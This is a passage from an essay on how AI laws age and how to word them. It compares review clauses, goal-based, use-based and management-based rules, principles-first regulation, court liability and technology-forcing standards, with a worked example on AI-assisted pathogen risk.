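American states have also revised their AI laws before the duties in them took effect. New York's legislators had agreed with the governor to rewrite the RAISE Act, and did so about three months after she signed it. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, and a state task force reported on the law's problems in early 2025. A bill to rewrite the law failed that May, so in August the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

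### What review clauses can do

The AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The 2026 amendment mentioned this duty when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. The annual review probably mattered less than public anger in January 2026, when people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. As with the polluted wells in California, visible harm seems to have forced the change.

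California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess every year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. It can recommend changes to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, so it's too early to judge how well this process works.

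California's review covers only the definitions of which models and companies fall under the law. The requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports could become outdated without the department having to address them. New York's law requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to publish annual reports, which could draw attention to such problems, but the law is not yet in force.

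The FCC's duty was stronger, because it had to repeal outdated rules as well as review them. AT&T Wireless's challenge failed, but it forced the FCC to defend the five-year wait. A developer that thinks California's threshold is out of date can only lobby the legislature.

### Too hard or too easy to change?

Lawmakers have so far revised or scrapped many AI rules within two years, although Dickinson warns that procedure will make such rules slow to adapt. The early record therefore gives little support to the fear that AI laws will be impossible to revise.

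Most of these changes were easy because, as with CBS's colour system, few people had come to depend on the rule. The main exceptions were companies that had prepared early. A software maker that spent a year getting ready for the EU's August 2026 deadline gained little over a rival that had waited, and may wait next time too.

Nielson argues in *Optimal Ossification* that slow procedures can be useful because companies can safely invest in complying with a rule if they know the regulator can't easily reverse it. The regulator may then not have to offer them as much in return. People also lose confidence in laws that change too quickly. These are good reasons not to keep moving deadlines, but not to keep a test that no longer measures anything. Companies would also find it easier to invest if they knew in advance when a regulator would review a test and what evidence would lead it to change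 the test.

Postponing a rule has proved much easier than updating one. Legislators can agree on a later date without settling what the rule should require, but to update a compute threshold they have to choose a new number that some companies will dislike. The main exception is China's standard for testing chatbots. Officials rewrote parts of it within 14 months, while companies were already using it.

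## Would rules that set goals instead of methods avoid the problem?

Legislators could write a goal into the law, such as preventing AI models from helping amateurs make biological weapons, without specifying the method. This would save them some of the work of updating thresholds and tests, because the goal would still make sense if developers started building models in a completely different way.

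Rules that set goals last longer than rules that set methods, but an official still has to decide whether a company has met the goal. Congress could let carmakers choose how to clean up exhaust because a laboratory could measure the pollutants in it. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe. Some scholars would therefore regulate what people do with AI. Others would make companies manage their own risks, start with broad principles and add rules later, or leave most oversight to the courts.

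### Rules about uses

Wang and colleagues want most AI rules to cover what a system does and the consequences, whatever technology it uses. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts or assess loans, and each use has its own dangers. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute, so a rule about the model itself tends to rely on those. Such a rule covers many uses but does little about any particular harm. A rule about lending would apply to any model that assessed loans, including one with an architecture not yet invented.

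Rules written around a specific technique also encourage evasion. European rules on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, a way of splicing genes together. Wang and colleagues report that seed producers responded by turning to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops can have the same commercially useful traits and may be at least as risky. Breeders had used mutagenesis for decades before the rules existed, but the rules gave them another reason to prefer it.

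Rules about consequences work badly when the harm is irreversible, because a penalty after an engineered pandemic would not undo the harm. Wang and colleagues accept technical rules if three conditions hold: a neutral rule would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They suggest that a rule requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people might qualify. They also take the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously, so their exception covers much of what frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. Their main advice is therefore more useful for hiring software than for the most advanced models.

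### Neutral wording can age too

A law that names no particular technology can still become outdated. Dickinson gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. Among other things, the act made it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a government computer. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every machine connected to the internet, and computers soon became standard in offices. Read broadly, the law made it a federal crime for an employee to check personal email at work against company policy. Lower courts disagreed about that reading until 2021, when the Supreme Court rejected it by six votes to three in the case of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for private reasons.

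Dickinson tells this story as a warning against passing laws about new technology. It is also evidence against relying on broad wording and the courts, because broad wording caused the trouble and judges took 25 years to narrow it.

Congress tried to keep the Copyright Act of 1976 neutral about technology, but it did not foresee the disputes that home video recorders would cause. Film studios sued Sony that year, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 1984, when it decided by five votes to four that people could tape programmes to watch later.

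The legal scholar Paul Ohm has criticised technology-neutral wording in surveillance law. If a statute names a technology, legislators have to decide again how much power the police should have when the technology changes. Neutral wording extends the old power to the new technology without that debate. Similarly, a duty to prevent "harmful output", written with chatbots in mind, could one day apply to cars and kitchen appliances.

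### Making companies plan

Cary Coglianese, who helped write the workshop report on performance standards, recommends a different kind of rule for AI, management-based regulation, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025). Under this approach, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) explains, a company must assess the risks its business creates and write a plan for managing them, and the regulator penalises companies that have no plan or don't follow it. According to *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), the Society for Risk Analysis' press release about their paper, Coglianese and Crum think AI is too varied for prescriptive rules to work as well. Unlike a fixed guardrail, a leash lets a dog explore, but Coglianese and Crum add that it protects people only while somebody keeps a firm grip on it.

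Lawmakers have mostly taken this approach already. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), almost all Western regulation of AI so far, mandatory or voluntary, is management-based, meaning that companies write their own plans for managing risk. Such rules are unlikely to freeze a method of testing or oversight, because a company can change its plan when it finds a better method.

The drawback is that the company also decides how ambitious its plan will be. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, discusses "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up the committees and paperwork a regulator expects but otherwise operates much as before. Symbolic compliance is well documented in other industries.

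Outside checks can make this harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon begin approving and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. They doubt that private checking is enough without a strong public agency behind it. American AI regulation has no equivalent of the system for stockbrokers, in which an industry body, FINRA, enforces laws that Congress built up over nearly a century, under the oversight of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

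### Principles now, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI law should start out vague and become more specific. Its examples include the principle that advanced AI systems should be safe and secure, and the rule that developers must fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. That rule would be a design standard, and a developer who used a better training method instead would be breaking the law.

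They would begin mainly with principles, have regulators and outsiders watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Rules would probably follow as knowledge grew. Their advice rests on seven assumptions, and they say that more rules might be better if these don't hold:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
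- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The assumptions about regulators are hard to reconcile, because officials who know too little to write a good rule may also know too little to spot the flaw in a company's safety argument. The last assumption is more realistic for a company with billions in revenue than for a start-up. Montgomery and colleagues quote the workshop report's observation that some firms would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to work it out.

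The plan also depends on somebody writing the rules later. If a government adopts principles but never hires the experts to do that, its AI law could stay vague for decades. The 510(k) route for medical devices was also supposed to be temporary, and it has lasted for decades.

### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson would prefer governments to pass very few laws about new technology. Judges already apply general rules on negligence, fraud and defamation to machines of all kinds. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company faced liability for libel because its directory had printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", and the court didn't need a statute on printing errors. Dickinson thinks the maker of a chatbot that falsely accuses somebody of a crime is similarly liable if the design was defective, or if the company learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.

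Blame is harder to assign when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can find the fault in its software. Dickinson thinks courts could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance. They could also hold the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness, or presume it was careless and let it prove otherwise.

Legislators could also adopt a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, which Dickinson describes. An AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm at a task than the weighted average for everyone doing it, human or machine. Suppose the weights are shares of miles driven. People drive 90% of the miles and crash twice per million miles, while AI systems drive the other 10% and crash once per million. The average is 1.9 crashes per million miles, so an AI system that crashes 1.8 times counts as reasonable. Once AI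 systems drive 90% of the miles, the average falls to 1.1, and the same system no longer counts as reasonable. The standard would tighten without legislators having to choose a new number.

This works for crashes because they are common enough to count. For harms that are rare and enormous, a lawsuit comes too late, and the company may not have enough money to pay. Courts can also take years to clarify the law, or never do so. One of Dickinson's examples is the lawsuit over a driver who died in 2018 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, steered into a highway barrier. Tesla settled in 2024, before a jury could decide who was at fault.

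Ramzanali and Lenhart object to governing AI with laws written for other purposes, because each improvised use makes the next problem harder to solve, a result they call regulatory debt. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Their criticism applies more to officials' use of old statutes than to judge-made law. Dickinson also distrusts official discretion and would probably dislike the export-control episode as much as they do.

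### The case for naming the method

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has defended environmental rules based on particular technologies. Agencies can write them fairly quickly, companies know what to install, and inspectors can check that it is there. Since 1993, American presidents have told agencies to prefer performance standards, but agencies still often choose design standards. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that design standards are easier to monitor and enforce. Another may be lobbying by the companies that would benefit.

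Between 1995 and 1998, Montana set no numeric daytime speed limit and required only that drivers keep to a reasonable speed. Drivers could not know what was legal, and the state's supreme court struck the rule down as too vague in the case of a man ticketed for driving 85 mph.

Dickinson draws on Louis Kaplow's comparison of the costs of rules and standards. A precise rule costs more to write, while a general standard costs more to apply. Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $10,000 each time an official applies it, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $100,000 each time. The rule becomes cheaper after 50 cases. If technology makes the rule obsolete every two years, those 50 cases must come within that time for it to save money. Thousands of employers use software to screen job applicants, so a precise rule for them can easily pay for itself. Only a handful of companies build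 the most advanced models, so a precise rule for those models may never pay for itself.

A goal-based rule would therefore suit frontier AI if officials could measure whether developers had met the goal. Suppose a law limited the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 a year. Officials would need to see about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the limit was being met. With 30 models in use, that would take a century. If a legislature instead told companies to "be safe", officials would have nothing to check, though Montgomery and colleagues recall that people at the Federal Aviation Administration often called this the purest performance standard.

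In practice, officials would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as evaluations, and companies would soon ask which evaluations officials would accept. By answering, officials would in effect be prescribing a method again.

### When forcing a result works

Rules that demand more than companies can currently deliver have sometimes worked very well when officials can measure the result. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) compares two American rules. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to a requirement that electric utilities install scrubbers to remove pollutants from smoke. The industry predicted bankruptcies, but the EPA helped to pay for three pilot plants that tested rival designs, and scrubbers turned out to be inexpensive. But California's 1990 rule on zero-emission vehicles led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits and few such vehicles,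 because carmakers saw no affordable way to comply.

Hart draws twelve conditions from the research on environmental rules. Each makes innovation more likely, but no condition or combination of them guarantees it. The table gives my assessment of frontier AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Companies expect compliance to be expensive | Mostly not, since most laws require plans, tests and reports |
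| Promising technical solutions are in sight | Partly: filters and monitors exist, but no dependable way to test how a model will choose to behave |
| Companies have money to spare | Yes, at the largest developers |
| Competition is strong but not extreme | It is strong, and perhaps extreme |
| Companies can't easily escape by moving abroad | Partly: laws cover models sold locally, but copies cross borders easily |
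| Higher authorities are unlikely to relax the rules | No: President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the EU postponed many duties |
| Enforcement is credible | Mostly untested |
| Governments also support the technology | Partly, through public AI institutes |
| Regulators use performance standards | Rarely |
| Regulators and companies share information openly | Not much: most developers keep their compute figures secret |
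| Regulators understand the industry well | Unevenly |
| Companies expect the rules to get stricter | Unclear: American states are adding duties while the EU has delayed some |

Money is the only condition that frontier AI clearly meets. Governments could meet some of the others by hiring more experts or no longer postponing deadlines. But the list omits measurability, the condition that AI most obviously fails, because Hart's research concerned pollution, which people can usually measure.

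Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, call the strictness of a regulation the most important influence on innovation. A weak goal can leave companies free to improve something else. Hart gives the example of American fuel economy standards in the 1990s and 2000s, which were so loose that carmakers used better engines to make cars faster and heavier instead of more fuel-efficient.

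Rules that require the best available technology have a similar weakness. They spread good existing methods to companies that lag behind, but may give the leaders no reason to go further. The EU's requirement that developers use state-of-the-art evaluations could have this effect, because a developer that invents a more demanding test for its models raises the standard it must then meet.

Ashford and colleagues also found that some uncertainty helps. If companies know exactly what the law will require, they do only that, while too much uncertainty can stop them from doing anything. Government concern about PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, led manufacturers to start looking for substitutes years before formal rules arrived. The review of AI companies' practices reports that they too sometimes change their behaviour in anticipation of regulation. This supports starting with principles,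 as long as companies believe stricter requirements will follow.

### One aim, three wordings

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping amateurs make dangerous pathogens. It could write that aim in three ways:

- **A named test:** the developer must ask the model 500 official questions about dangerous biology, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- **A measured result:** in a trial using harmless stand-in tasks, untrained people with the model may succeed at most five percentage points more often than people with only the internet.
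- **A duty to justify:** the developer must give the regulator a written argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't materially help amateurs. It may release the model only if the regulator accepts the argument.

All three could work for a chatbot that stays the same between releases. But developers could switch to an architecture that keeps learning from its users after release and doesn't reason in words.

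Models could still pass the named test, but the result would mean much less. A model that passed in January might be able to help somebody by June over several weeks of ordinary-looking work, without receiving a question like those in the test. Officials could not act until the legislature changed the rule.

The trial would still measure the right thing, but it would be slow and expensive. If 20% of the people using only the internet succeeded, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% in the other group. With 100 people in each group, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more. They would also have to repeat the trial as the model learned. Developers would ask to use something cheaper, most obviously a set of questions.

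The duty to justify would not need to be amended. A developer could no longer argue that the model stayed as tested, or that a monitor read its reasoning, so it would have to produce new evidence. For example, it might limit what the model could learn after release and repeat its tests every week. But the regulator would have to judge that evidence for an unfamiliar kind of system, and might interpret "materially" more strictly for one company than for another. If it gave in to developers too easily, the duty would become a formality.

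I think the best version would combine the duty to justify with tests. The statute would contain the duty, and the regulator would publish the tests in guidance that it could change without new legislation. A failed test would block release unless the developer showed that the test was faulty, but a pass would never be enough. Developers would dislike having no score that guaranteed approval, and small ones would find it hardest to plan around. The regulator could help them by publishing examples of arguments it had accepted and rejected.
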